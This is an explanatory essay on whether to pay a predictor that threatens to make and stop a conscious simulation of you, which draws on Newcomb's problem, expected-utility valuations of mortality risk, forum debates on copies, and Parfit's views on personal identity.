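# Should you pay a predictor who threatens to simulate you and then stop the simulation?

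## What exactly does the predictor threaten to do?

The predictor demands $1,000 and says that if you refuse, it will run an exact simulation of you and then stop the simulation for good. The simulated person is conscious and starts out with all your memories. The predictor foresees your choices almost without error, and you know it tells the truth about its plans. Such predictors, which online writers often call Omega, appear in many of the hardest cases in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is unsure about the world. In a cruder version used for comparison, the predictor demands the same $1,000 and, if you refuse, flips a fair coin and kills you if it lands heads.

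If you refuse to pay the $1,000, the predictor will simulate you and then stop the simulation. This can seem equivalent to a coin flip that gives you a one in two chance of dying, because there will be two people with your memories and one of them will soon end. It can also seem like an empty threat, because when the predictor switches off its computer, you will still be sitting where you were, in good health and with your $1,000. The disagreement is partly about what copies are worth and partly about the wording, which leaves open when the predictor makes the copy and whether the copy could be the one hearing the threat. The idea that you might be the copy grew out of an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem.

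### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. A predictor sets two boxes in front of you, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this, and that the predictor has an excellent record.

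| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. He favoured taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise you to take both, whether it was full or empty, and since you already know the advice, you may as well follow it.

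*Causal decision theory* (CDT) generalizes that reasoning into the rule that you should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Let q be your probability that the opaque box is full. Your choice cannot change q, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so under CDT you should take both for any q.

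Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go for you. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. You would then expect $990,000 if you learned that you took one box, but only $11,000 (a 1% chance of the million plus the sure thousand) if you learned that you took both. So you should take one box under EDT, and with these payoffs the same holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

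*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) recommends the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to everything you might observe. Before the predictor studied you, the expected payoff was about $1,000,000 for a policy of taking one box and about $1,000 for a policy of taking both, so UDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does. The two theories differ if both boxes are glass and the predictor puts in the million only when it foresees that you would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. Once you see the million, EDT recommends taking both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 would no longer be evidence of anything good. UDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because people whose policy is to take both boxes rarely find the million there.

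### How simulation entered the problem

Nozick didn't explain how his predictor works. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post of November 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a predictor this good must be running a copy of you. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, and argued that your choice of boxes is as hard to predict as anything else about you, since you can base it on any memory you like. The chooser in the post remembers Camp Kirkville, a counselor named Andrew and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in the three names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that didn't know about the camp could not have predicted this. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", after the complete problems in computer science, where a method for solving one gives a method for solving every problem in its class.

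If Aaronson is right, there are two of you facing the boxes, and you cannot tell which one you are. Pinching yourself does not help, because your double does the same. For Aaronson, this also explains why taking one box pays even though your choice cannot affect the past. If you are the simulated chooser, you decide before the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and your decision causes that outcome in the ordinary way.

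He also ruled out letting a coin decide as a way around the problem. Suppose you take one box with probability p, and the predictor, which can foresee p but not the outcome, puts in the million with probability p. Your expected winnings are 1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)², which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p = 1, so you do best to take one box for certain.

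Readers of the post challenged the claim that prediction requires a whole copy of you. A commenter called Wolfgang pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that you could make the choice depend on any childhood memory, so anyone who can predict that choice can predict your others too. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people with limited minds can tie a decision to any arbitrary part of their experience. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that the predictor has to model whatever might affect your choice, and that this makes it another instance of you at least at the moment of choosing. Wolfgang's later objection seems to me the hardest to answer, and it doesn't depend on any view about brains. If the simulation argument became famous, a predictor could simply check whether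 you had heard of it and accepted it.

People often predict each other reliably without simulating anyone. Your friends know that you would not sell your house for $1,000, and they don't need to run a copy of you in their heads to know it. Simulation is therefore one method a predictor might use, and a predictor making a threat has to say whether it used simulation.

The statistician Radford Neal reached Aaronson's conclusion independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He had written a paper on the idea some twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. His argument needs no special definition of "you". Nozick had ruled out time travel and other backward causation, so the only plausible mechanism Neal could see was that the predictor measures your brain in great detail and simulates your decision. If consciousness depends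 on what a system does and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, that simulation is another conscious being, and you cannot know that you are not it.

Neal acknowledged that this assumes a brain can be copied exactly, which may be impossible if its workings depend on quantum effects, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing it. It also assumes that the simulated chooser cares about the original's winnings, out of sympathy or because both meant to give the money to charity anyway. Under these assumptions, even CDT can recommend taking one box. If s is your probability of being the simulation, taking one box causes an expected gain of s × $1,000,000 for the original, and taking both causes an expected gain of (1 − s) × $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected gain when s exceeds 1 in 1,001.

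In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked Aaronson what the simulated you finds on opening the box. Aaronson answered that it might find the million dollars or nothing, or might vanish once it had decided. He thought the outcome made no difference, because he had been assuming that the simulated you has no goals apart from those of the real you. This assumption is convenient for Newcomb's problem, but it is much less natural for a creature with all your memories and your ordinary wish to be alive tomorrow. Without that assumption, the predictor's method is itself a danger to whoever is inside the simulation.

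Some authors rule out this danger by stipulating that the predictor's models, however detailed, have no experiences. Anyone who has an experience in front of the boxes can then conclude that they are the original. The stipulation is useful for studying Newcomb's problem, but it removes the present puzzle, because you could not be a copy and the predictor would harm nobody by closing the program. The threats below assume that the models do have experiences.

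### The threats

A *copy* is a conscious simulation that begins with exactly your memories and character. The *original* is the person the predictor copies. *Stopping* a copy means ending the simulation for good, with nothing saved. You can avoid each threat by paying $1,000.

In the *coin threat*, you pay or the predictor flips a fair coin and kills you on heads. There are no copies.

In the *later-copy threat*, if you refuse to pay, the predictor makes a copy of you, runs it for an hour and then stops it. The copy is made after you refuse and remembers refusing, so you know while choosing that you are the original. Neither this threat nor the coin threat requires foresight, because the predictor can wait for your answer and then act on it.

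In the *indistinguishable-copy threat*, unless you pay, the predictor will make a copy of you as you were just before the conversation began. The copy will have the same conversation, unable to tell that it is a copy, and the predictor will then stop it whatever it answers. If the copy refuses to pay, the predictor will make no further copies, which prevents an endless series.

In the *predictive-copy threat*, the predictor has learned your choice by first giving a copy of you the same choice. In the unconditional form of the threat, the predictor stops the copy after it answers, whether or not it agrees to pay. In the conditional form, the predictor stops the copy only if the copy refuses, and a copy that pays goes on living in the simulation.

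| Threat | When does the predictor make the copy? | Does your choice affect its creation? | Does your choice affect its stopping? | Could you be the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Never | No copy | No copy | No |
| Later-copy | After you refuse | Yes | Yes: refusing brings about both | No |
| Indistinguishable-copy | After the original refuses | Yes, if you are the original | Only if you are the original | Yes, if the original refused |
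| Predictive-copy, unconditional | Before the original chooses | No | No | Yes |
| Predictive-copy, conditional | Before the original chooses | No | Yes, if you are the copy | Yes |

"Affect" in the table means cause, so the table leaves out the evidence a choice provides, which matters to EDT. An original who faces the conditional predictive-copy threat cannot save the copy, whose fate is already settled, but refusing is still very strong evidence that the copy refused too and that the predictor stopped it. In the unconditional form, the predictor has no penalty left to impose. An original who pays loses $1,000 and saves nobody, and a copy has minutes to live whatever it says.

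The predictor's honesty also limits what it can say. A copy hears the same words as the original, so a predictor that says "I have not made a copy yet" tells the copy something false. In versions where you could be the copy, a truthful predictor has to refer to "the original" instead, for example by saying "If the original refuses, a copy will go through this conversation." If a truthful predictor tells you that you are the original, you can rule out being the copy.

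### Close relatives of these threats

In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, the forum user pallas described a game much like the indistinguishable-copy threat, but with prizes instead of punishments. You sit at a computer with two buttons. If the original presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 copies, each facing what looks like the same choice, and the original gets $10. If the original presses "not sim", the original gets $9 and the computer creates no copies. A copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Every player cares only about the money they receive themselves.

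Whether you are the original or a copy, pressing "sim" pays you a dollar more, and several commenters thought that was reason enough to press it. Others calculated the payment you should expect after each choice. If you press "not sim", you must be the original, and you leave with $9. If you press "sim", there are 1,001 of you, and the average payment is (10 + 1,000 × 2) / 1,001, or about $2.01. One commenter objected that this second calculation confuses a change in what you know with a change in how well anyone does, and compared it to destroying the evidence for global warming in order to expect less of it. The same problem arises whenever refusing creates the copy you might turn out to be. Another question in the post is what would change if the simulation ran a year later. Delay alone does not make this a later-copy threat, because a copy that runs next year but believes it is still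 this year could be you.

A smaller change of wording led to a disagreement in the discussion of Aaronson's lecture, which ends with a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil, about to launch an attack, learns that there is a perfect replica of him who cannot tell that he is the replica. In Elga's version, the doctor's enemies will punish the replica unless the replica surrenders. Aaronson misremembered this and said that the replica would die if the real doctor attacked. A commenter, Vilhelm S, noticed that this changes the reasoning. Dr. Evil can now reason that if he is the replica, pressing his button does no harm, and if he is the real doctor, the attack will kill somebody he does not care about. Aaronson conceded the mistake but thought the case against attacking survived, because perfect replicas make the same choice. The disagreement arose because the copy suffers for its own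 decision in Elga's version and for the original's decision in Aaronson's. The same difference separates the conditional predictive-copy threat from the indistinguishable-copy threat.

The closest match to the predictive-copy threat is in a short story by Yitz (2020), *Null-boxing Newcomb's Problem*. A trickster god offers a man named Maxwell two boxes, and the black one contains a spider if the god's computer predicted that he would take both. When Maxwell asks how the computer made its prediction, the god says it simulated a perfect copy of him and the program terminated as soon as the copy chose. Maxwell reasons that he may be that copy, in which case picking any box will end his life, so he leaves with nothing. He thinks he might come back when he is old and ready to die, and take both boxes for his children's sake.

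A commenter, Dagon, answered in the god's voice that the simulation had included this part of the conversation too. The computer can record walking away as another outcome, and the god can then end the simulation anyway. Yitz replied that the interesting question was what Maxwell should do under the rules as he had heard them. Under those rules, leaving does look safe, since only a choice of boxes ends the program. Leaving doesn't avoid the threats in the table, because the predictor asks for $1,000 and counts silence or walking to the door as a refusal.

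## How much is it worth paying to escape a coin flip for your life?

Nearly everyone with $1,000 to spare would pay to escape the coin threat, so the demand is too small to show how bad the threat is. The most you would pay is a better measure, and you can compare it with the most you would pay to escape each of the copy threats.

Economists usually calculate such amounts using expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for you. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An extra dollar usually adds less utility the richer you are, so the curve of utility against wealth flattens as wealth grows.

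Money is also of little use to you when you are dead. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser therefore give each person two utility curves, one for the wealth they have if they live and one for the wealth they leave if they die. The calculation below simplifies the second curve by setting the utility of death to 0 however much you leave behind, which assumes you have no heirs you care about.

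### The $90,000 benchmark

Let W be your present wealth and u(w) the utility of living with wealth w. If you refuse to pay, your expected utility is ½ × u(W) + ½ × 0, or u(W)/2. If you pay an amount c, you live for certain and your utility is u(W − c). The most you should pay, c*, is the amount that makes the two equal:

u(W − c*) = u(W)/2

Suppose you have $100,000 and u(w) = ln(w/$1,000), so every doubling of your wealth adds the same amount of utility. Living with all your money has utility ln(100), or 4.605. Half of that is 2.303, or ln(10), which is the utility of living with $10,000. So c* is $100,000 − $10,000 = $90,000.

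The $1,000 in the formula is the wealth at which the curve reaches 0 and living is no better than being dead. It is unrelated to the predictor's demand. If the predictor asks for only $1,000, paying lowers your utility by 0.010, while refusing lowers your expected utility by 2.303. With this curve, you should pay $1,000 to escape any risk of death greater than about 1 in 458.

Other curves give other amounts for the same person with $100,000:

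| Utility of living with wealth w | Most you should pay |
|---|---|
| w | $50,000 |
| ln(w/$10,000) | $68,377 |
| √w | $75,000 |
| ln(w/$1,000) | $90,000 |
| ln(w/$100) | $96,838 |

People who dislike financial risk more won't necessarily pay more. The square root curve shows less aversion to financial risk than the logarithmic curves, yet it gives a higher figure than the logarithmic curve that reaches 0 at $10,000. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, in *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk*, found that the relationship is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions because it depends on what else about the curve stays the same.

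Doubling every utility doesn't change how much you should pay, so the figure 4.605 means nothing by itself. Adding a constant to the utility of living does matter, because it widens the gap between life and death. If you add 10 to ln(w/$1,000), you should pay $99,933 and live on the remaining $67. With any utility curve, as long as death is worth 0, refusing halves your expected utility. A copy threat would have to do the same to be as bad as the coin threat.

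### Why the value of a statistical life gives the wrong answer

Governments already put a dollar value on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. Half of that is $7.1 million, but it doesn't follow that you should pay that much to escape the coin flip.

The official figure is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean that any of them would pay $14.2 million to save their own life, and most of them don't have that much money.

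The same gap appears with the benchmark curve. To escape a risk of death p, it is worth paying up to the amount c for which u(W − c) = (1 − p) × u(W). This gives c = $100,000 × (1 − 100^(−p)).

| Risk of death you escape | Most you should pay | Payment divided by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $4.61 | about $460,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $4,501 | about $450,100 |
| 1 in 10 | $36,904 | about $369,000 |
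| 1 in 2 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Certain death | $99,000 | $99,000 |

The value of a statistical life for this person is about $460,500. At that rate, escaping a coin flip for their life would cost over $230,000, more than twice everything they own. The rate falls as the risk grows because each payment leaves them poorer, which makes the next dollar harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. They imagine a community near a toxic waste dump that might pay $1 million to eliminate a risk of 0.1 expected deaths, and point out that a typical person who faced the whole one-in-ten risk alone would hardly pay that much.

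*Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021) estimates both ends of this scale from data on the spending, investments, health and insurance of American households. It puts the value of a statistical life at $4.98 million, but the most people would pay to avoid certain, immediate death at only $251,000. Like the benchmark, its model sets the utility of death to 0 and leaves out bequests.

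The small-risk figures are also shaky. Surveys often ask people what they would pay to avoid risks as small as 1 in 100,000, and many respondents give much the same answer whatever the size of the risk. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review in which fewer than 20% of 405 studies found that answers varied even weakly with the size of the risk reduction. The paper proposes asking about risks in the percent range, which people understand better, and then correcting for the distortions that large risks introduce. In its simulated surveys, the usual method applied to large risks underestimated the value of a statistical life by 30% to 37%, while the corrected method recovered the true value.

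The benchmark curve implies a lower value of life than official figures do. If someone with $100,000 and a logarithmic curve had a statistical life value of $14.2 million, they should pay all but a fraction of a cent of their money to escape the coin flip. So $90,000 is a convenient number for comparing threats, not an estimate of what real people would pay.

### Russian roulette

Zeckhauser also devised a puzzle about risks of this size, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. You have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, and you can pay to have one bullet removed. Would you pay more if the gun held one bullet or if it held four? Removing a bullet cuts your risk of death by one in six either way, but most people would pay more to remove the only bullet.

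Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational person should pay more when there are four bullets. Removing one bullet still leaves three in the gun, so you have a one in two chance of dying anyway, in which case you won't miss the money. This *dead-anyway effect*, as they call it, makes people facing a high risk willing to spend more on a given reduction in that risk. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

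Suppose your chance of survival is s if you don't pay and t if you do. You are indifferent when t × u(W − c) = s × u(W), so only the ratio of s to t matters. Removing the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver raises your chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, which is worth $53,584 on the benchmark curve. Going from four bullets to three raises it from 2/6 to 3/6, which is worth $78,456. Going from five bullets to four is worth $90,000, the same as escaping the coin flip, because both double your chance of survival.

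The economist Steven Landsburg discussed a variation in *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on the blog The Big Questions. You can pay to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two, or one bullet from a gun that holds four. Almost everyone would pay more to remove both bullets, but Landsburg, drawing on Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, argued that both offers are worth the same:

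1. Removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun is worth the same as removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, since you escape a one in three risk either way.
2. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that someone executes you before you play with the three-chamber gun. Your payment matters only if you escape execution, and then your situation is the same as before. So you should pay the same amount.
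3. A six-chamber gun with four bullets, one of them for sale, gives you exactly these odds. Half the time one of the three other bullets kills you, and half the time you are playing with three chambers and one bullet.

Landsburg admitted that he failed the test too. A commenter called Keith calculated that if your life is worth V, removing two bullets is worth V/3 and removing one of four is worth V/6. Landsburg replied that Keith had subtracted the whole payment even in the cases where the player dies. With three bullets left, the value of paying x is (V − x)/2, not V/2 − x. Another commenter, Jonathan Kariv, asked why the argument wouldn't also work if there were a 50% chance of being set free instead of executed. The argument fails in that case because if you were set free, you would still care how much you had paid.

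In the LessWrong discussion *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a commenter imagined a gun with a trillion chambers. Two are empty, one holds a bullet you can pay to remove, and the rest hold bullets you can't. You will almost certainly die, but you should still pay as much to remove that bullet as you would if the gun had only those three chambers. Another commenter found the puzzle easier if you pay only when you survive.

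One participant in the discussion had been averaging only over the futures in which they survived, and didn't see why they should care about losing things in futures where they were dead. If you count that way, you lose nothing from the coin threat and should refuse to pay even $1. The benchmark includes the futures in which you die and gives them a value of 0. It also assumes that only one of heads and tails will happen, although some physicists think that both outcomes of a quantum coin occur, in different branches of the world.

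In the coin threat, paying removes the whole risk, so you would certainly be alive to feel the loss of the money. The dead-anyway effect would apply if the predictor let you pay to remove the risk in two parts. If you still had all your money, reducing your risk of death from 50% to 25% would be worth $78,456, and reducing it from 25% to 0 would be worth $68,377. But after paying $78,456 for the first reduction, you would have only $21,544 left, and you should pay no more than $11,544 for the second. The two payments add up to $90,000, and the high-payment effect is much stronger here than the dead-anyway effect.

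### What the calculation leaves out

If you care about your heirs, you have less reason to pay, because they inherit your money if you die. Suppose leaving them any given amount is worth a fifth as much to you as living with it. The most you should pay to escape the coin flip then falls from $90,000 to $84,151.

Dependants who need your future earnings can have the opposite effect, because your death is then worse than 0. If your death is worth −1, you should pay up to $93,935. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that an extra dollar may be worth more to a breadwinner who dies than to one who survives, since the family will have lost an income. That would explain why breadwinners buy life insurance, and it would reverse the dead-anyway effect.

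Friedrich Breyer and Stefan Felder pointed out in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) that the usual explanation of the effect assumes there are no annuities or life insurance. Suppose you could make a fair contract that gives your estate to an investor if the coin kills you and pays you $100,000 if it doesn't. You would then have $200,000 if you refused to pay and survived, and the most you should pay to avoid the flip would fall to $85,858. You probably couldn't arrange such a contract before you had to answer the predictor.

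Borrowing matters much more. If you could borrow $400,000 against your future earnings, W would be $500,000 and you should pay up to $477,639. Hugonnier and colleagues count future earnings as wealth in their estimate, so a person at gunpoint in their model gives up the value of those earnings as well as their savings.

Real people also don't treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe substantial evidence that people systematically violate the theory. They often value certainty more than it allows, which would explain why people pay so much to remove the last bullet. If you give a 50% chance of survival only 40% of the weight of certain survival, you should pay $93,690 to escape the coin.

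You might also care how you came to die. The LessWrong post says its author would feel like a victim if killed by one of the bullets that weren't for sale, but like a "dumb cheapskate" if they could have bought their way out completely. The coin threat lets you buy your way out completely, so someone who feels this way would pay more than $90,000 to escape it. Others would pay less because they object to rewarding extortion. Henry, a commenter on Landsburg's post, thought that anyone but a coldly rational person would care how much money went to the people who had forced them to play.

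## Is making and stopping a copy the same as a coin flip?

In the later-copy threat, the predictor makes the copy only after you refuse, and stops it an hour later. The argument that this is as bad as the coin threat goes like this:

1. After the copying, two people remember being you and refusing to pay.
2. When you hope to survive, you hope that someone with your memories and character will carry on your life. The copy has your memories and character as fully as the original does.
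3. So before the copying you have no reason to expect to be one of these people rather than the other, and you should give each a probability of one half.
4. The predictor will stop one of them within the hour.
5. So refusing gives you a one in two chance of dying.

If the argument works, you should pay up to $90,000 to escape, as in the coin threat. The argument also implies that if the predictor makes N copies and stops one of them, your risk is 1/(N + 1). On the benchmark curve, escaping is worth $36,904 with nine copies (a 1 in 10 risk) and $4,501 with 99 copies (a 1 in 100 risk).

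The third step is the doubtful one. You don't know beforehand how a coin flip will turn out, but you do know before the copying that the original will stay in the chair and the copy will end after an hour. If you are still unsure of anything, it can only be which of the two you will be. Philosophers call a belief about which person you are, or what time it is, a *self-locating belief*.

### Cakes for Alice

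MugaSofer (2013), in *Ethical Zombies*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument about cakes. Alice cares only about eating cakes. A truthful superintelligence offers to flip a fair coin, give her three cakes on heads and take one away on tails. She accepts because she would gain one cake on average. The next day it offers to simulate her once instead. The copy will live out her life as she would have, except that it will get three cakes, and the original will get nothing. Alice decides that this is equivalent to the first deal and accepts again. MugaSofer asked anyone who disagreed what odds of getting cake Alice should give after the simulation starts and before the cakes arrive.

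The draft then applies the same reasoning to death. MugaSofer argued that simulating someone a billion times and switching off one simulation is equivalent to exposing them to a one-in-a-billion risk of death. On the benchmark curve, escaping that risk is worth less than a twentieth of a cent. But the reasoning also implies that if you simulated a whole society a trillion times, the people in any one simulation would hardly matter, even if you used it as a private torture chamber. MugaSofer called these people ethical zombies because this would be so even though they are conscious and can beg for mercy. MugaSofer found this hard to believe and asked readers to look for a flaw.

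One reader answered that adding a nice world to a large number of nice worlds must be better than adding a torture world, and that the worlds that already exist shouldn't affect that choice. This seems right, since the people in the torture world suffer just as much however many happier versions of them exist.

The most useful criticism came from a commenter who doubted that Alice's odds meant anything. Before the copying, Alice can predict how many of her copies will get cake and act on that prediction. But "I will get cake" is unclear when two people will have an equal claim to be "I". The commenter argued that what she should do depends on how much she cares about her copies, an idea that Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* turns into a general method. If she doesn't care about them, harm to one of them is nothing like a risk to herself. If she wants her copies to have similar lives,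 harming one is worse than exposing her to the corresponding risk. The two are equivalent only if she cares about her copies' average welfare. The commenter asked what would happen if she cared about their total welfare.

In the cake example, Alice should accept whether she cares about the average or the total, because the copy's three cakes raise the average by one and a half and the total by three. The copying deal isn't quite the same as the coin flip, though, because the original loses no cake. If the original had to give up one cake, the average would rise by one, as with the coin, and the total would rise by two. An Alice who cared only about the original should then refuse, because she would lose a cake.

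### Average and total views

The two views differ sharply on the later-copy threat. On the *total view of copies*, you add up the value of all your copies' lives, including your own, and on the *average view of copies*, you take the mean. Suppose the copy's hour is worth about 0 and living with your $100,000 is worth 4.605, as before.

| | Value if you refuse | Most you should pay |
|---|---|---|
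| Coin threat | 4.605 × ½ = 2.303 | $90,000 |
| Later-copy threat, average view | (4.605 + 0) / 2 = 2.303 | $90,000 |
| Later-copy threat, total view | 4.605 + 0 = 4.605 | $0 |

The average view gives the same answer as the coin because dividing by two people has the same effect as multiplying by a probability of one half. But in the coin threat, the half is the chance that you will be alive to enjoy the money. In the later-copy threat you will certainly be alive, and the average falls because the predictor has added a very short life to the lives being averaged.

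The forum post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* offers a reason for taking averages. When you calculate an expected utility, you average over your possible future selves, so you value an even chance of 10 or 0 the same as a certain 5. If you accept that, perhaps you should also average over a group of people, and the argument seems even stronger for a group of your own copies. But possible futures exclude each other, which weakens the analogy. If the coin lands heads, the future in which you keep your money never happens, whereas making a copy doesn't prevent the original's future from happening.

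Averaging also has strange implications for copies who live full lives. Suppose that if you refuse, the predictor will make a copy and let it live out its life in the simulation with the equivalent of $10,000. That life is worth 2.303, so the copy would be glad to exist. The average would still fall from 4.605 to 3.454, and on the average view you should pay up to $68,377 to prevent it. The same forum discussion quotes a passage with a worse example, attributed there to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Under the average principle, a population of millions who are each tortured all their lives is better than one person tortured very slightly more. A tortured person who accepted the average view of copies would therefore have to welcome millions of copies who were each tortured very slightly less.

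The total view also has problems. If the predictor offered to make a copy that would live out its life with the equivalent of your $100,000, the total would double. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $99,000 for the copy to exist, even though life with the remaining $1,000 would be no better for you than death. Few people care about their copies that much. But you don't need the total view to refuse to pay in the later-copy threat. Someone who cares only about the original should also pay nothing, because nothing happens to the original.

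### Ten threats in a row

If the two threats were equivalent, they should stay equivalent when the predictor repeats them. If the predictor makes the coin threat ten times and you refuse every time, your chance of surviving is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If it makes the later-copy threat ten times instead, the original is certain to survive.

Suppose 1,024 people each refuse ten times. After the coin threats, you would expect one to be alive. After the later-copy threats, all 1,024 are alive, and the predictor has made and stopped 10,240 copies. A company that had insured all their lives would expect to pay 1,023 claims in the first case and none in the second.

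Someone who believes in the equivalence can answer that an insurance company cares only about the original, and that the 10,240 copies also remembered being customers. But the average view, which counts those copies, doesn't match the coins either. After your first refusal, your list of lives already includes one stopped copy. If you pay the second time, you divide the value of your life by two, and if you refuse, you divide it by three. With n − 1 stopped copies behind you, the most you should pay to prevent the next one is the amount c for which

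u(W − c) / n = u(W) / (n + 1)

| Threat | Most you should pay to escape the coin | Most you should pay to prevent the copy, on the average view |
|---|---|---|
| First | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | $90,000 | $78,456 |
| Third | $90,000 | $68,377 |
| Tenth | $90,000 | $34,207 |

The table assumes that you refused all the earlier threats and still have your $100,000. The tenth coin is as dangerous as the first. The tenth copy has the same hour of life as the first, but the average view gives you much less reason to prevent it.

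You could avoid this by leaving out copies that are no longer running. Each threat would then be worth $90,000 again. But the harm would last for only an hour, and stopping the copy, which you were supposed to fear, would end it by returning the average to 4.605.

### The fission riddle

*The I-Less Eye*, a forum post by R. Wallace, also raises a puzzle about your "chance" of being the original after several copies. You copy yourself 100 times, one copy after another, with the original always returning to the machine. If you have a 50% chance of coming out of each copying as the original, your chance of being the original at the end is 1/2^100, or less than one in a million trillion trillion. But there are 101 people at the end, so it seems that your chance should be 1/101, which is also what you would say if the machine had made all 100 copies at once.

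*Anthropics*, a short forum note on the riddle, defends 1/101. After the second copying there are three people. All of them remember the first copying, but the newest didn't exist then, so that person's memory is false. If you are equally likely to be any of the three, there is a 2/3 chance that your memory of the first copying is real. Half of that, 1/3, is your chance of being the original. Halving at every step gives 1/4 instead, because it assumes you went through every copying you remember. Making the same correction at each later step leads to 1/101.

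Commenters pointed out that this ignores what the copies know. If everyone remembers how many times they have stood in the machine, the first copy remembers one copying and the other two remember two. The first copy can work out that it isn't the original, and the other two should each give themselves a 50% chance of being the original. Another commenter, avturchin, thought the answer depended on the timing. If the machine works so fast that all 101 people have the same memories, the chance is 1/101, but if it makes one copy an hour, the chance is 1/2^100. The note's author conceded that the note had problems.

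Charlie Steiner explained in the comments where both numbers come from. Suppose the original has a tattoo that the machine doesn't reproduce, and nobody can see whether they have it or remember how often they were copied. If all 101 people bet their favourite charity's money on having the tattoo, one wins and 100 lose, so the fair odds are 100 to 1 against. Now suppose someone puts your boxed heirloom at random in the room of the original or the newest copy after each copying. The chance that it stays with the original all 100 times is 1/2^100. That would also be your chance of staying the original if you were like the heirloom, a soul that the machine put into one of two bodies at random each time. Steiner thought this picture was mistaken. Before the first copying, you can be certain that you will be the person with the tattoo at the end, because nobody else could be.

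If the predictor makes and stops ten copies one after another, step-by-step halving gives you a 1/1,024 chance of survival, but if it makes all ten together and stops them together, your chance is 1/11. In both cases, the same number of people live for an hour and the original survives. Ten coins, by contrast, have a 1/1,024 chance of all landing tails whether you flip them together or separately.

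The forum post *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities* describes a case in which a scientist clones you while you sleep, and when you wake you can't tell whether you are the original. The post argues that no probability of being the original exists, because "I" refers to whoever is having this experience, and no random process selected that person from the two. The case against the equivalence doesn't need a claim this strong. You can accept that both people should say "50%" when they wake and still deny that the original faced a 50% risk the night before.

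### Parfit's cases

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that cases like these show we are wrong about what matters in survival. In one, you are an identical triplet. Your body is fatally injured, and so are your brothers' brains. Surgeons divide your brain and put one half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up have your character, seem to remember your life and believe they are you.

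People have survived with half of their brains destroyed, so if only one of the transplants had worked, you would have survived. When both work, you can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two different people who may never meet again. You also can't be only one of them, because nothing favours one over the other. So it seems that you are neither. But your relation to each of them is the same as if the other transplant had failed, so Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity means that someone has your memories, intentions and character, and more than one person can have them.

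The argument for the equivalence starts from the same symmetry but assumes that you can survive as only one of the two people. In Parfit's account, each of them has everything that matters. If one dies an hour later, the other still has all of it, and you are as well off as if only one transplant had worked. Losing one of two continuers is therefore very different from a 50% risk of having none.

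Parfit's *Branch-Line Case* is closer to the predictor's threat. Normally, a teletransporter scans your body and destroys it, and another machine builds an exact replica of you on Mars. One day a new scanner leaves you intact but damages your heart, and you have only a few days to live. Your replica promises to look after your family and finish your book. Parfit thought that dying this way, with a replica to continue your life, was about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find the replica a poor consolation. He compared the days when you and the replica are both alive to the last hour you are awake after taking a sleeping pill that makes you forget that hour.

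In the later-copy threat, these roles are reversed. The copy has a short time left, and the original will live on. If Parfit is right, the copy should now take comfort, because someone with nearly all its memories will go on living. Even if you could somehow turn out to be the copy, you would lose very little, whereas if the coin lands heads, nobody is left to continue your life.

Suppose Parfit is wrong, and surviving requires the same brain or body. Then the original in the Branch-Line Case is right to be terrified, because the person on Mars is someone else. But then the predictor's copy is someone else too. Its death might be terrible for the copy, and you might pay to prevent it, as you might pay to save a stranger, but you aren't in danger yourself.

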